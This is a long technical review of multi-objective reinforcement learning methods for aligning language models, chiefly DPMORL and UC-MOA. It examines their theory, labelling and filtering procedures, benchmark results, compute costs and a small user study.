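| DeepSeaTreasure | 0.90 | 0.85 | 2.54 | 2.59 |
| FruitTree | 0.67 | 0.65 | 3.21 | 3.42 |

DPMORL led clearly on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On MountainCar it tied with two rivals on constraints, which the paper counts as a win, and on both grid worlds it lost on the variance objective. The paper names GPI-LS as the strongest competitor there, but its tables show that GPI-PD was the rival that beat DPMORL. In the three-objective tests on Hopper and FruitTree, DPMORL won on both measures, with constraint scores of 0.67 to 0.36 on Hopper and 0.38 to 0.35 on FruitTree.

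The thresholds $c$ in the constraint measure come from the range of returns that DPMORL's own policies produced. If those returns give weighted scores between 0 and 10, no threshold exceeds 10, so a rival method that can reach 15 gets no credit for scoring above 10. Drawing the thresholds from all the methods' returns would have been fairer.

The variance objective has a different problem, because it can prefer a dominated policy. Suppose that, on a single objective, one policy always scores 0 and another scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second policy dominates the first, but with a weight of 0.2 on the mean and 0.8 on the standard deviation, the first gets 0 and the second gets $0.2\times0.5-0.8\times0.5=-0.3$. A lower score on this measure is therefore no evidence that a policy fails to be distributionally Pareto-optimal, and a higher score is weak evidence that a method finds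 such policies. Constraint satisfaction is sounder in this respect, because the probability of meeting a requirement is the expected value of a non-decreasing step function.

The results on the standard measures are more puzzling. DPMORL also had the highest average utility under random *linear* preferences in four of the five environments, with 3,493 on Hopper against 2,374 for the next best. The rivals optimise linear preferences, and a non-linear utility function can't beat a true linear optimum on a linear measure, so the rivals must have been some way short of their own optimum. Part of DPMORL's lead on constraints may have the same cause, perhaps that PPO learned these tasks better. Running DPMORL with 20 weighted sums in place of its 20 learned utilities would have separated the effect of the utilities from that of PPO, but the paper has no such test. On hypervolume, DPMORL again led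 in four environments and came last in DeepSeaTreasure.

The tables omit the variation between training runs, which seems considerable. DPMORL's average utility on HalfCheetah with 20 policies was 1,749 in a separate test of how many policies are needed, but 1,190 in the main results, for what looks like the same set-up. Differences such as 0.67 against 0.65 are too small to mean anything on this evidence.

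### What is left for a single response

A language model that answers one prompt is a much simpler case. The reward models score the finished response, so the return is zero until the last token and equals $\mathbf{r}(x,y)$ after it. Vamplew and Foale list rewards that arrive only at the end among the cases where the state needs no augmenting. DPMORL's payment reduces to $u(\mathbf{r}(x,y))$ minus a constant, and the training objective becomes

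$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[u(\mathbf{r}(x,y))\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

This is ordinary RLHF with $u(\mathbf{r}(x,y))$ as the single reward. If $u$ is linear, the reward is the weighted sum again. Weighted sums and utility-based methods both turn the reward vector into one number, but utility-based methods also allow $u$ to be nonlinear.

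That difference can be large. The optimal policy has the same form as before, with $u$ in place of the weighted sum:

$$\pi_u(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(u(\mathbf{r}(x,y))/\beta\big).$$

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. A joke scores (1, 0), a dry answer scores (0, 1) and a middling reply scores (0.45, 0.45). At $\beta=0.1$, a model trained on the product of the scores plus 0.01 times their mean gives the middling reply 79% of the time. At the same $\beta$, a model trained on a weighted sum of the scores gives it 23% of the time with equal weights, and less often with unequal weights.

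The KL penalty has to stay outside the utility function, as it does in this objective. Vamplew and colleagues warn that extra reward terms that don't change the optimum in single-objective training may change it when a non-linear utility is applied to the combined reward. The penalty also limits the theorem, as it did the guarantee for weighted sums. For a strictly increasing $u$, $\pi_u$ is certain to be distributionally Pareto-optimal only among policies at least as close to the reference model as $\pi_u$ is.

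Without the KL penalty, the best policy would always give each prompt its highest-utility response, so any utility function that ranked the responses in the same order would lead to the same behaviour. In the control tasks, an action can have random consequences, and the curvature of the utility function determines which gambles are worth taking. A language model with fixed reward models faces no such gambles on a given prompt, because the only randomness is its own sampling. Curvature and scale therefore matter only because of the KL penalty. Doubling the utility function in the example raises the middling reply's share from 79% to 97%, exactly as halving $\beta$ would. The doubled function ranks the replies in the same order, but it moves the model further from the reference model.

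### What changes over several turns

For multi-turn conversations, a developer has to decide whether to apply the utility function to each turn or to the whole conversation. Suppose one assistant scores (1, 0) on two objectives in its first turn and (0, 1) in its second, while another scores (0.4, 0.4) in both. If the utility is the minimum of the conversation's total scores, the first assistant has a utility of 1 and the second 0.8. If the minimum is taken for each turn and the results are added, the first has a utility of 0 and the second still has 0.8. With a linear utility function, the two methods give the same result.

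A utility function applied on a single timescale may miss harms that arise on others. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that assigns three workers to toxic tasks. A large dose in one day does immediate harm, while a moderate total over a month and a small average dose over years each do a different kind. Existing criteria each apply the utility function on only one timescale, but the paper argues that a responsible employer has to monitor all of them together. It proposes a combined utility function and calls the lack of methods for such problems a gap in the field. Chatbots plausibly have the same problem, since one dangerous answer does immediate harm, while too many jokes become tiresome only over a long conversation.

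If the utility applies to the whole conversation, the policy has to depend on the rewards received so far. Vamplew and Foale point out, as earlier work had not, that the agent therefore needs access to rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning. For a chatbot, that could mean running every reward model after every turn. This is unnecessary when the state already determines the past rewards, as it often does in a conversation, because the transcript is in the model's context and the reward models score nothing else. The language model would still have to infer those scores from the text, so providing them as numbers might be easier.

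The exception doesn't apply when rewards depend on something outside the transcript, such as a user's private rating. A model that predicts the average reward is a poor substitute. In the two-step example, it would predict (2, 2) for the first step every time, which doesn't help the agent choose the next payment. Vamplew and Foale extend the example with a safe alternative that always ends at (3, 3). An agent trained on true rewards ignores it and earns 4, but averages 2 when deployed with predicted rewards. An agent trained on predicted rewards takes the safe option and earns 3, so Vamplew and Foale recommend training on whatever reward information will be available after deployment.

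## How does UC-MOA condition a language model on a utility function?

UC-MOA (Utility-Conditioned Multi-Objective Alignment) trains one language model to follow any of about ten utility functions, each represented by a letter in the prompt. DPMORL trains a separate policy for every utility function, which would take a lot of compute with language models. Cheng and colleagues instead identify which utility function each existing response suits best, then fine-tune a single model to produce responses that suit the function each letter represents. They use only supervised fine-tuning, partly to avoid the instability of reinforcement learning.

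They posted the paper in March 2025 and revised it in May. Cai, one of the two lead authors, lists it as a preprint on a personal web page, but the latest news item there is from May 2025, so the paper may have been published since.

### Labelling the responses

The utility functions are small monotone networks, built with the method Cai and colleagues introduced for DPMORL. Each training example pairs a prompt $x$ with a response $y$. For HH-RLHF, Cheng and colleagues use only the responses that annotators preferred. They label each example as follows.

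1. Reward models score the response on every objective, and a linear rescaling maps the scores to between 0 and 1. Call the result $\mathbf{z}$.
2. Each utility function $\hat g_i$ turns $\mathbf{z}$ into a single number.
3. For each function separately, the number becomes a percentile rank among all $N$ samples, where the lowest value has rank 1 and the highest has rank $N$:
$$\text{percentile}_i=\frac{\text{rank of }\hat g_i(\mathbf{z})}{N}.$$
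4. The label $i^*$ is the index of the function with the highest percentile rank.
5. A text marker and the letter for that index go at the end of the prompt.

In an example from the paper, an assistant's answer about merging onto a highway scores −0.85 for harmlessness and 0.63 for helpfulness. Its percentile ranks under the ten utility functions range from 24.68% to 67.67%. The third function gives the highest rank, so the prompt gets the letter c.

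The table below ranks four responses with invented scores under two utility functions, one that averages each response's two scores and one that multiplies them. It leaves out the small linear term that makes every function strictly increasing.

| Response | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Average | Rank by average | Product | Rank by product | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 0.1 | 0.55 | 100% | 0.10 | 50% | Average |
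| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.25 | 100% | Product |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.07 | 25% | Average |
| 4 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.35 | 25% | 0.12 | 75% | Product |

If the labels came from raw utilities, all four responses would be labelled "average", because the product of two numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed their average. The model would then never be trained on an example of the product function. Percentile ranks solve this problem because they depend only on how a function orders the responses, not on how large its outputs are. Every function also wins or ties for at least one label, since its highest-scoring response has a rank of 100%.

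However, the label doesn't record how good a response is. Response 4 is worse than response 2 on both objectives, but both get the label "product", and fine-tuning treats them as equally good examples of it.

### Imitating and then filtering

The first stage of training is offline, meaning it uses only the existing dataset. The model learns to reproduce each response from the prompt and the response's label, using the same loss as RiC but with the label's letter in place of the scores.

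With unlimited data and capacity, a model given the letter for function $i$ would imitate the responses for which function $i$ has the highest percentile rank, which is quite different from maximising function $i$.

To see how different, suppose that helpfulness and harmlessness scores in the data are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the objectives don't conflict. Suppose the library has three functions: helpfulness alone, harmlessness alone and the average of the two. We can then calculate the average scores for each label exactly. The last column covers only responses whose winning percentile rank is at least 70%.

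| Label | Share of the data | Average helpfulness, harmlessness | The same, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42% | 0.64, 0.26 | 0.86, 0.32 |
| Harmlessness | 42% | 0.26, 0.64 | 0.32, 0.86 |
| Average | 17% | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.78, 0.78 |

Before filtering, a user who cares only about helpfulness would do better with the label "average" than with the label "helpfulness". A response that is excellent on both objectives stands out most on the average, so it gets that label. The helpfulness label ends up on many bad responses, because a response that is poor on both objectives stands out least on the average and is labeled "helpfulness" or "harmlessness" instead. The model also learns to be less harmless when given the helpfulness label, although nothing in the data forces a trade-off.

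Filtering fixes the first problem, because the helpfulness label then leads to the most helpful responses. The second problem remains, with an average harmlessness of only 0.32. The labels would still reflect relative strengths with real rewards, which aren't uniform or independent, and with a library of ten functions, which would divide the data more finely.

In its online rounds, UC-MOA trains the model on a filtered set of the model's own responses. The model answers prompts, and the reward models and utility functions label the answers as before. The label depends on the answer's own scores, so an answer can serve as an example for any function. UC-MOA then discards answers below a utility threshold and fine-tunes the model on the rest with the same loss. Cheng and colleagues run up to two rounds. They list 1,000 samples in the settings for online generation and lower the learning rate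 from about $1.4\times10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$.

The March version of the paper mentions predetermined thresholds without giving a number, and the May version sets the threshold at 0.7. If this threshold applies to the winning percentile rank, as in the table, about 53% of responses with the original spread of scores would pass. With ten functions, 30% would pass if the functions all ranked the responses identically, and 97% would pass if their rankings were independent. A more diverse library therefore weakens the filter, because a response has more chances to rank highly under at least one function.

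The filter's effect also depends on which responses the new ones are ranked against. If UC-MOA ranks new responses among themselves, the standard rises as the model improves. If it ranks them against the original data, the filter would accept almost all responses from a much-improved model. Cheng and colleagues define $N$ only as the total number of samples, which is consistent with either method.

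### From a preference vector to a letter

A user doesn't normally know which letter to ask for. UC-MOA therefore accepts a preference vector $\mathbf{w}$ and turns it into target scores with the linear map that Yang and colleagues had tried in RiC, which places each target a fraction $w_k$ of the way up its reward's range. It evaluates every utility function at this target and picks the one with the highest value. When all the rewards have the same range, rescaling the target to between 0 and 1 simply gives back the preference vector, and the rule becomes

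$$i^*=\arg\max_i\;\hat g_i(\mathbf{w}).$$

This step compares raw utilities across functions, which the percentile ranks were meant to avoid. Cheng and colleagues justify this by saying that the reward distribution is more stable at this point and that there are fewer candidate responses, but neither reason addresses the differences in scale between the functions' outputs.

Suppose that one function is helpfulness, $z_1$, and another is twice harmlessness, $2z_2$. For a user with weights (0.6, 0.4), the first function has a value of 0.6 and the second 0.8, so the user gets the harmlessness function despite caring more about helpfulness. Only users who put more than two thirds of the weight on helpfulness get the helpfulness function. Adding a constant can skew the choice even more. If the second function were $z_2+1$, it would have the higher value for everyone except a user with all the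 weight on helpfulness, for whom the two would tie. Neither the scaling nor the constant changes the training labels, so the model could follow both letters perfectly and users would still get the wrong one.

Such mismatches are likely because the library's diversity objective rewards differences in scale. Cheng and colleagues describe normalising the inputs to the utility functions but not their outputs. They do normalise values separately for each utility in an experiment that checks whether the model follows a given letter. If their code does the same when it matches users, differences in scale matter much less.

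Even then, the rule can pick the wrong function. Suppose that the library contains helpfulness alone and the weighted sum $0.55z_1+0.45z_2$, both of which range from 0 to 1. For a user with weights (0.55, 0.45), the weighted sum describes that user's preferences exactly, but its value at the target is

$$0.55^2+0.45^2=0.505,$$

while helpfulness alone has a value of 0.55 and wins. The function that assigns the highest value to a target need not be the one that shares the user's priorities.

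The rule does work for a variant that Cheng and colleagues also test, which uses linear utilities $\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{z}$ with weights $\mathbf{v}$ of Euclidean length one. Among vectors of equal length, the one with the largest dot product with $\mathbf{w}$ is closest to it in direction, so each user gets the function with the closest weights. The learned utility functions have no comparable constraint.

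A preference vector also doesn't show how a user values combinations of scores. Someone who wants both qualities in the same reply and someone who is happy with either might both state equal weights. UC-MOA would give them the same letter, even though their utility functions differ in the way the non-linear library was built to capture.

### From scored examples to a letter

The May version adds a second way to choose the letter, which can in principle tell these two users apart. The user scores a few example responses, and UC-MOA finds the utility function that fits those scores best by least squares. If the user gives score $s_j$ to a response with reward vector $\mathbf{z}_j$, the selected index is

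$$i^*=\arg\min_i\;\sum_j\big(\hat g_i(\mathbf{z}_j)-s_j\big)^2.$$

This is a better test of whether a function reflects the user's priorities, because it compares the function's scores directly with the user's. But it is still sensitive to scale. Suppose a user gives the four responses in the first table scores of 0.4, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. These scores are almost exactly four times the responses' products, and they rank the responses in the same order. Yet the squared errors add up to about 0.85 for the product and 0.31 for the average, so least squares selects the average, which ranks the responses quite differently.

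Multiplying each function by its own best-fitting constant before the comparison would fix this, and the product would then fit almost perfectly. Comparing rank orders would also work here, and would match how UC-MOA labels its training data.

### Can language models follow numbers in a prompt?

Cheng and colleagues use letters because they think language models read numbers unreliably. For example, they say a model may fail to tell whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. They argue that RiC has this weakness because it writes target scores into the prompt. They also say, incorrectly, that Rewarded Soups puts reward values into prompts. That method averages the parameters of several models.

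The analogy with 9.11 and 9.8 is loose. Comparing two unfamiliar numbers requires some understanding of decimals, whereas a model fine-tuned on RiC's prompts only has to learn which responses go with which scores. RiC also rounds the scores to one decimal place, so the model sees the same few dozen values repeatedly.

The letters may still help because there are so few of them. If two rewards each ran from −2 to 2, RiC would have 1,681 possible pairs of rounded scores. With about 160,000 training examples, that is 95 per pair on average and far fewer for the rare pairs near the Pareto front. Ten letters would have 16,000 examples each on average. But a developer could get the same advantage by using ten numbers, since it comes from having few categories. None of the seven experiments in the March version changes only how the prompt expresses the trade-off, so they can't separate the effect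 of the symbols from that of the utility functions or the filter.

One recent test found that models respond poorly to numerical targets. In *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini for responses with exact scores on five attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4. One target was 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. They tested two targets on each of two datasets, and counted how often a model hit all five scores on prompts where its ordinary response had missed the target.

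Including the target scores and a description of the scale in the prompt had hardly any effect. The models succeeded between 2.15% and 9.46% of the time, and their total distance from the target across the five attributes fell by at most 0.10 points compared with no instruction.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Pre-Control, doesn't require the language model to read the target. A small network predicts the final attribute scores from the model's hidden state $h$, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token. At each step of generation, Pre-Control shifts the hidden state to bring the predictions closer to the target:

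$$h\;\leftarrow\;h-\alpha\,\nabla_h\sum_k w_k\big(V_k(h)-\tau_k\big)^2.$$

$V_k(h)$ is the predicted score on attribute $k$, $\tau_k$ is the target score, $w_k$ is the attribute's importance, and $\alpha$ is the step size. On the same tests, this succeeded 6.60% to 30.68% of the time.

Pre-Control beat prompting in every case, but it also missed most targets, so much of the difficulty must come from the task itself, which requires hitting five scores exactly. A model that got each score right 60% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 8% of the time. More importantly for UC-MOA, neither model had been trained on prompts with target scores. The results therefore show that small models don't follow such numbers without training, but leave open whether they can learn to.

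Models trained on numerical weights seem to learn them well. MO-ODPO and MAESTRO both write the weights into the prompt as numbers, and both steered well in their developers' experiments. So did the preference-conditioned policy in *One Model for All*. However, MO-ODPO did badly when Lee and colleagues re-ran it. These results count against the claim that numbers in prompts are a serious obstacle, at least when training teaches the model what they mean. They don't show that numbers work better than letters, because nobody in these experiments compared the two within one method.

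### What a fixed set of letters gives up

UC-MOA's ten letters can select at most ten kinds of behaviour, so as a user's weights change, the response style stays the same until the rule picks a different function, and then changes abruptly. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by conditioning a DPO-style model directly on the objective weights, so every preference vector is a valid input. For weights it never saw in training, such a model may interpolate sensibly from nearby ones.

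The letters that UC-MOA uses to represent utility functions have no meaningful order, so the function for d need not lie between those for c and e. A model that confuses c with d could therefore give a completely different response, whereas a model conditioned on numerical weights that treats 0.7 as 0.6 will probably give a similar one.

Choosing at random between two letters would give intermediate scores on average, but each response would still be conditioned on one letter or the other. A larger library would make the jumps between letters smaller but leave fewer training examples for each one.

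The letters are also hard to interpret. Most people can guess what "80% harmless" means, but finding out what c means requires plotting a neural network or reading sample responses. A new training run can also produce a different library in which c stands for something else. Developers could describe each function, for example as "both qualities in the same reply", and let users choose from a menu. Users could then pick a non-linear utility directly, without the target-score rule or a set of scored examples, but developers would have to check that each description fits the learned function.

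## Does UC-MOA deliver distributional Pareto-optimality?

Cheng and colleagues prove that UC-MOA gives a distributionally Pareto-optimal policy for every letter, but the proof assumes that training has already found the best policy for each utility function. Supervised learning on labelled responses gives little reason to expect that, and most of the published experiments measure only average rewards. The evidence is better for the more modest claim that UC-MOA produces good average trade-offs with little compute.

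### The theorem and its assumption

Write $\pi_i$ for the model's behaviour when the prompt contains the letter for utility function $\hat g_i$. The May version of the paper assumes that, for every $i$,

$$\pi_i\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g_i(\mathbf{z}(x,y))\big],$$

where $\mathbf{z}(x,y)$ is the rescaled reward vector. The theorem concludes that every $\pi_i$ is distributionally Pareto-optimal.

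This is Cai and colleagues' theorem applied once per letter. Each $\hat g_i$ is strictly increasing because of its small linear term, so any policy that stochastically dominated $\pi_i$ would have a higher expected $\hat g_i$, which the assumption rules out. The proof is easy because the hard part of the claim, that the letters' shared weights are optimal for all ten functions at once, is assumed.

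The paper's definition of dominance also omits a condition that the proof needs. It requires only that one distribution have at least as much expected utility as another under every non-decreasing function. Every distribution meets this requirement when compared with itself, so every policy would dominate itself and none could be distributionally Pareto-optimal. Requiring the two distributions to differ, as Cai and colleagues do, fixes the definition. It also fixes the proof, whose strict inequality comes from the cases where the paired outcomes differ.

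No training run finds an exact maximum, so the guarantee matters in practice only if it survives a small error. Suppose that $\pi_i$ is within $\delta$ of the best expected utility and that another policy stochastically dominates it. Pair their outcomes so that the other policy's outcome $\mathbf{X}$ is never worse than $\pi_i$'s outcome $\mathbf{Y}$ on any objective. The learned part of the utility function can't be lower at $\mathbf{X}$ than at $\mathbf{Y}$, so the linear term alone gives

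$$0.01\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(X_k-Y_k)\Big]\;\le\;\delta.$$

The dominating policy's mean score can therefore be up to $100\delta$ higher. If scores lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.001 allows a dominating policy to score up to 0.1 higher on average, and an error of 0.01 leaves no guarantee.

### What imitation learns

UC-MOA belongs to a family of methods that learn from past behaviour labelled with its outcome. *RvS* (2021) puts many of them into a common framework, in which the outcome can be a goal the agent reached or the average reward it earned. In UC-MOA, the outcome is the letter. With unlimited data and capacity, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the next token $y_t$ under such a model:

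$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},i)=\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\frac{P(i\mid x,y_{\le t})}{P(i\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

$P(i\mid\cdot)$ is the probability that the finished response will get the letter for function $i$. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for a policy conditioned on a vector of returns. The fraction gives more weight to tokens that make the letter more likely, whether or not they raise the utility.

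Suppose that the responses with a given letter have utilities spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. A model that fits these data perfectly produces responses with the same spread of utilities, averaging 0.7. A model that maximised the utility function would produce responses with a utility of 0.9, or higher if possible. The difference of at least 0.2 is far larger than the error that the theorem could allow.

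The online rounds narrow this gap by an amount that depends on how UC-MOA ranks new responses. Suppose the filter keeps responses with a percentile rank of at least 0.7 under this one function, and the model imitates those responses perfectly.

| Responses ranked against | Average before filtering | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original data | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The other new responses | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

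In the first case, progress stops after one round because every new response already passes. In the second, the average approaches 0.9 but can't exceed it through perfect imitation. Real models might exceed 0.9 by generalising, or improve more slowly because the online learning rate is low.

Filtering also depends on the model sometimes producing excellent responses by chance. Each perfect round of imitating the top 30% multiplies the probability of a top response by about 3.3, so two rounds multiply it by about 11. A response that starts at 1% would reach about 11%, but one that starts at 0.01% would reach only about 0.1%. The rarer response would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples from the original model.

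UC-MOA's definition of the percentile rank suggests that it ranks responses to different prompts together, which would be a further problem. If answers to an easy prompt have utilities between 0.7 and 0.9 and answers to a hard one between 0.3 and 0.5, the top 30% of the pooled answers all belong to the easy prompt, so the model gets no examples of how to answer the hard one better. Ranking several responses to the same prompt against each other would avoid this.

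### When conditioning on an outcome works

These weaknesses are well known in reinforcement learning. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, studied agents that learn from recorded episodes labelled with their total reward and then receive a high total as the target. They prove that the agent's average return falls short of the target by at most

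$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac1\alpha+2\Big)H^2.$$

$H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ limits how often an action has an unusual result, and $\alpha$ is the lowest probability, over all starting states, that the recorded behaviour reaches the target. The target must also fall at each step by the reward received. The agent is optimal if $\varepsilon$ is zero, $\alpha$ is positive, and the target is the best attainable return from each starting state.

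A language model answering one prompt meets the first condition, because its sampling is the only source of randomness. The other two conditions are harder to meet.

The target has to be the best attainable return for each prompt, but UC-MOA's letter doesn't specify a return. Responses worth 0.5 and 0.9 can have the same letter, so even unlimited data wouldn't make the offline model optimal. A simple improvement would be to add a second symbol for how highly the response ranks under the chosen function. A user could then ask for function c at the top level, for example. In the example above, a model that imitated only the top tenth of responses would average 0.88 without any online rounds.

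The data must also contain the target outcome often enough. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the agent takes the better first action only when given a high target, but the recorded episodes reach such returns with probability at most about $10^{-H/2}$, where $H$ is the episode length. The amount of data required therefore grows exponentially with $H$, even though no action has a random result. Methods that combine what they learn from individual steps avoid this problem, whereas the results of imitating whole episodes depend on the quality of the best recorded ones.

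UC-MOA's offline data include only the preferred response from each HH-RLHF pair, so a typical prompt appears with one response and one letter. The model has to infer from other prompts how to respond to this one under the other nine letters. A large pre-trained model may well do this, but the theory assumes unlimited data and so doesn't guarantee it.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found that, on most of the standard control datasets they tested, the best methods used dynamic programming, which estimates the value of individual steps. Outcome-conditioned learning did well on a small set of human demonstrations that were already good but not optimal. These demonstrations are probably closer to UC-MOA's training data, since it learns from responses that annotators preferred. Their analysis covers only fixed datasets, whereas UC-MOA's online rounds can add better examples.

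Randomness becomes a problem in longer conversations. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe an agent that can either take a certain reward of 1 or gamble. One gamble sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. In their data, a third of the episodes that earned 1 came from this gamble. An agent that imitates those episodes therefore gambles a third of the time and averages

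$$\tfrac13\times(-2.5)+\tfrac23\times1\approx-0.17,$$

although it could have had 1 every time. More data wouldn't help, because the successful episodes leave out the gambles that failed.

Paster and colleagues prove that such an agent can reliably reach a target only if knowing the target gives no information about the environment's random events. They therefore group episodes so that an episode's group gives no information about those events, and condition the agent on each group's average return. On a stochastic version of Connect Four, where the highest possible score is 1, this method scored 0.99 and ordinary return conditioning scored 0.80.

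Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks with this kind of randomness. Suppose an assistant makes a risky joke in its first turn, and the conversation goes well only if the user happens to like it. If UC-MOA labelled whole conversations by their final scores, it could learn the joke from the conversations that went well and repeat it to users who would be offended. Its published experiments avoid this problem because they label single responses.

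### Fronts and ablations

Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on six pairs of objectives. Three pairs came from harmlessness, helpfulness and humour on the assistant task, and three from different scorers of Reddit summaries. They compared UC-MOA with Rewarded Soups and RiC. The May version of the paper adds multi-objective RLHF to the comparison. They report that UC-MOA had the outermost front on every pair.

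The plots probably show an advantage, but its size is uncertain. The main text of the March version says UC-MOA's fronts dominate RiC's, while the appendix says only that they do so "in several regions of the objective space". That version gives no hypervolumes or variation between training runs. The May version's discussion of four of the six pairs leaves out multi-objective RLHF, the most demanding baseline in principle.

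The choice of reward models could also matter. Lee and colleagues found that RiC's front collapsed when they re-scored its responses with different reward models. They describe RiC as supervised fine-tuning on relabelled data, which is also true of UC-MOA, but they did not include UC-MOA in their comparison, so it is unclear whether its front would also collapse.

Two of the ablations (tests that change or remove one part of a method) give evidence about the theorem's assumption. In the first, one online round moved the fronts outwards and a second round moved them further. If the offline model had already maximised its utility functions, the online rounds could not have raised their expected values. Higher average scores don't prove that expected non-linear utilities rose, but that is the natural explanation. Cheng and colleagues stopped at two rounds, so their results don't show whether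 a third would have helped.

The other ablation replaced the learned utility functions with linear ones, which gave worse fronts on all six pairs. Cheng and colleagues conclude that linear functions capture a narrower range of trade-offs. But no available policy can score higher on a weighted sum than the policy that maximises it. If training had maximised the linear functions, the front from the learned functions could not have passed outside the linear front at those weights. The result suggests that the training procedure doesn't maximise the functions it is given, although noise could explain small differences.

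The linear functions may also have been badly chosen. According to the paper, their weights were sampled uniformly from the unit circle. If this is literally true, about three quarters of the functions would have at least one negative weight and would reward a lower score on some objective. The sampling may have been limited to the quarter of the circle where both weights are positive.

The number of utility functions mattered less. Five gave slightly worse fronts than ten, while ten and fifteen gave nearly identical ones. This is reassuring for average trade-offs, but the plots don't measure how well the model serves users with non-linear preferences, so ten functions may not be enough for them.

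### Computing cost

UC-MOA's clearest advantage is that it needs less compute. On the assistant task, multi-objective RLHF took 726.5 GPU hours, about 64 times as many as the full version of UC-MOA.

| Method | GPU hours, assistant task | GPU hours, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.5 | 15.9 |
| RiC | 20.3 | 5.7 |
| UC-MOA, offline only | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| UC-MOA, one online round | 10.1 | 2.4 |
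| UC-MOA, two online rounds | 11.3 | 2.8 |

Cheng and colleagues don't say whether these figures include training the library of utility functions. The functions are three-layer networks with only a few inputs, so including their training would probably change the figures little.

UC-MOA's advantage over RiC in training time is harder to explain. The two methods have the same stages, and Cheng and colleagues say their online process follows RiC's except for how it selects the label. Replacing a few numbers with a letter shouldn't halve the training time. The difference probably comes from settings such as the number of training steps, in which case RiC could be sped up in the same way.

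The GPU hours that the other baselines need also depend on how researchers run them. The tables in the March version are for ten preferences. If the figure for multi-objective RLHF is too, each run took about 73 GPU hours, roughly twice as many as each of the two Rewarded Soups experts. That gap is large for runs that differ mainly in whether they train on a weighted sum of the rewards or on a single objective's reward. Lee and colleagues reported 20.12 GPU hours for RiC, almost the same as Cheng and colleagues did, but only 18.53 for Rewarded Soups. Cheng and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that UC-MOA needs little compute, but they don't establish a reliable ratio between its GPU hours and those of Rewarded Soups.

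### Does the model follow the letter?

Cheng and colleagues tested one letter on one pair of objectives, harmlessness and humour. They gave the model the letter for the ninth utility function, scored its responses under all ten functions and normalised the values for each function separately. The ninth function had the highest mean, 0.68, while the others ranged from 0.49 to 0.58. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model reliably follows the requested objective.

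This comparison can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't show what happens with a different letter. Even after normalisation, some utility functions give higher averages than others on the same responses. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their square roots average 0.67 and their squares average 0.33, although both functions range from 0 to 1. Even if the model ignored the letter, one function would still score highest, and it could be the ninth.

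A proper test would fill in a table of expected utilities for every letter and function:

$$U_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_i}\big[\hat g_j(\mathbf{z}(x,y))\big].$$

Cheng and colleagues report one row of this table, which compares ten functions under one letter. But their assumption is about columns. They assume that each function $j$ gets at least as much expected utility from its own letter as from any other, so $U_{jj}\ge U_{ij}$ for every $i$. Comparing within a column also removes the problem of scale, because every entry uses the same function. With ten letters, the full table would need only ten times as many responses as the published test.

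Passing this test would show that the letters work relative to one another, but all ten policies could still be far from optimal. A harder test is best-of-$N$ sampling, using $\hat g_i$ to choose which response to keep. If the model's utilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 on each prompt, choosing the best of four raises the average from 0.70 to 0.82. Any clear improvement would show that the model had not maximised its utility function among all possible policies.

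### The user study

The May version also reports a study in which twelve people voted on responses to five prompts. UC-MOA received 46 of the 60 votes, or 77%. The study is useful because reward models did all the other scoring, but its effective sample size is much smaller than 60.

The votes are not independent, because all twelve raters judged the same responses. If one response was obviously funnier, most raters would choose it, and each extra vote would add little information. UC-MOA could have reached 46 votes by winning three prompts unanimously, taking ten votes on the fourth and losing the fifth completely. With 60 independent votes, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points. If raters always agreed on each prompt, there would effectively be five observations, and the standard error would be about 19 points. The true standard error is between these values.

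Another problem is that raters were asked about humour, but the paper presents the result as satisfaction with both objectives. A model that was funnier and less careful could have won the same votes. The study therefore supports the claim that people found UC-MOA's responses funnier on a few prompts, but it provides no evidence about the trade-off. A handful of responses per method is also too few to show a distribution.

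### What average scores leave out

A policy that stochastically dominates another must also have better average scores. So if UC-MOA's fronts really are the outermost, none of the rival models in those plots stochastically dominates any UC-MOA policy on those fronts. But the same would be true of any method with the outermost front, including one trained only on weighted sums. And the theorem is about all available policies, of which the plots contain only a few dozen.

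The plots also can't show the benefit that non-linear utility functions are supposed to bring. In the earlier chatbot example, a user who multiplies the two scores was better off with a model that always scores (0.45, 0.45) than with one that alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). On a plot of averages, the second model would look better, at (0.5, 0.5), so a model that served such users well could look worse than one that didn't.

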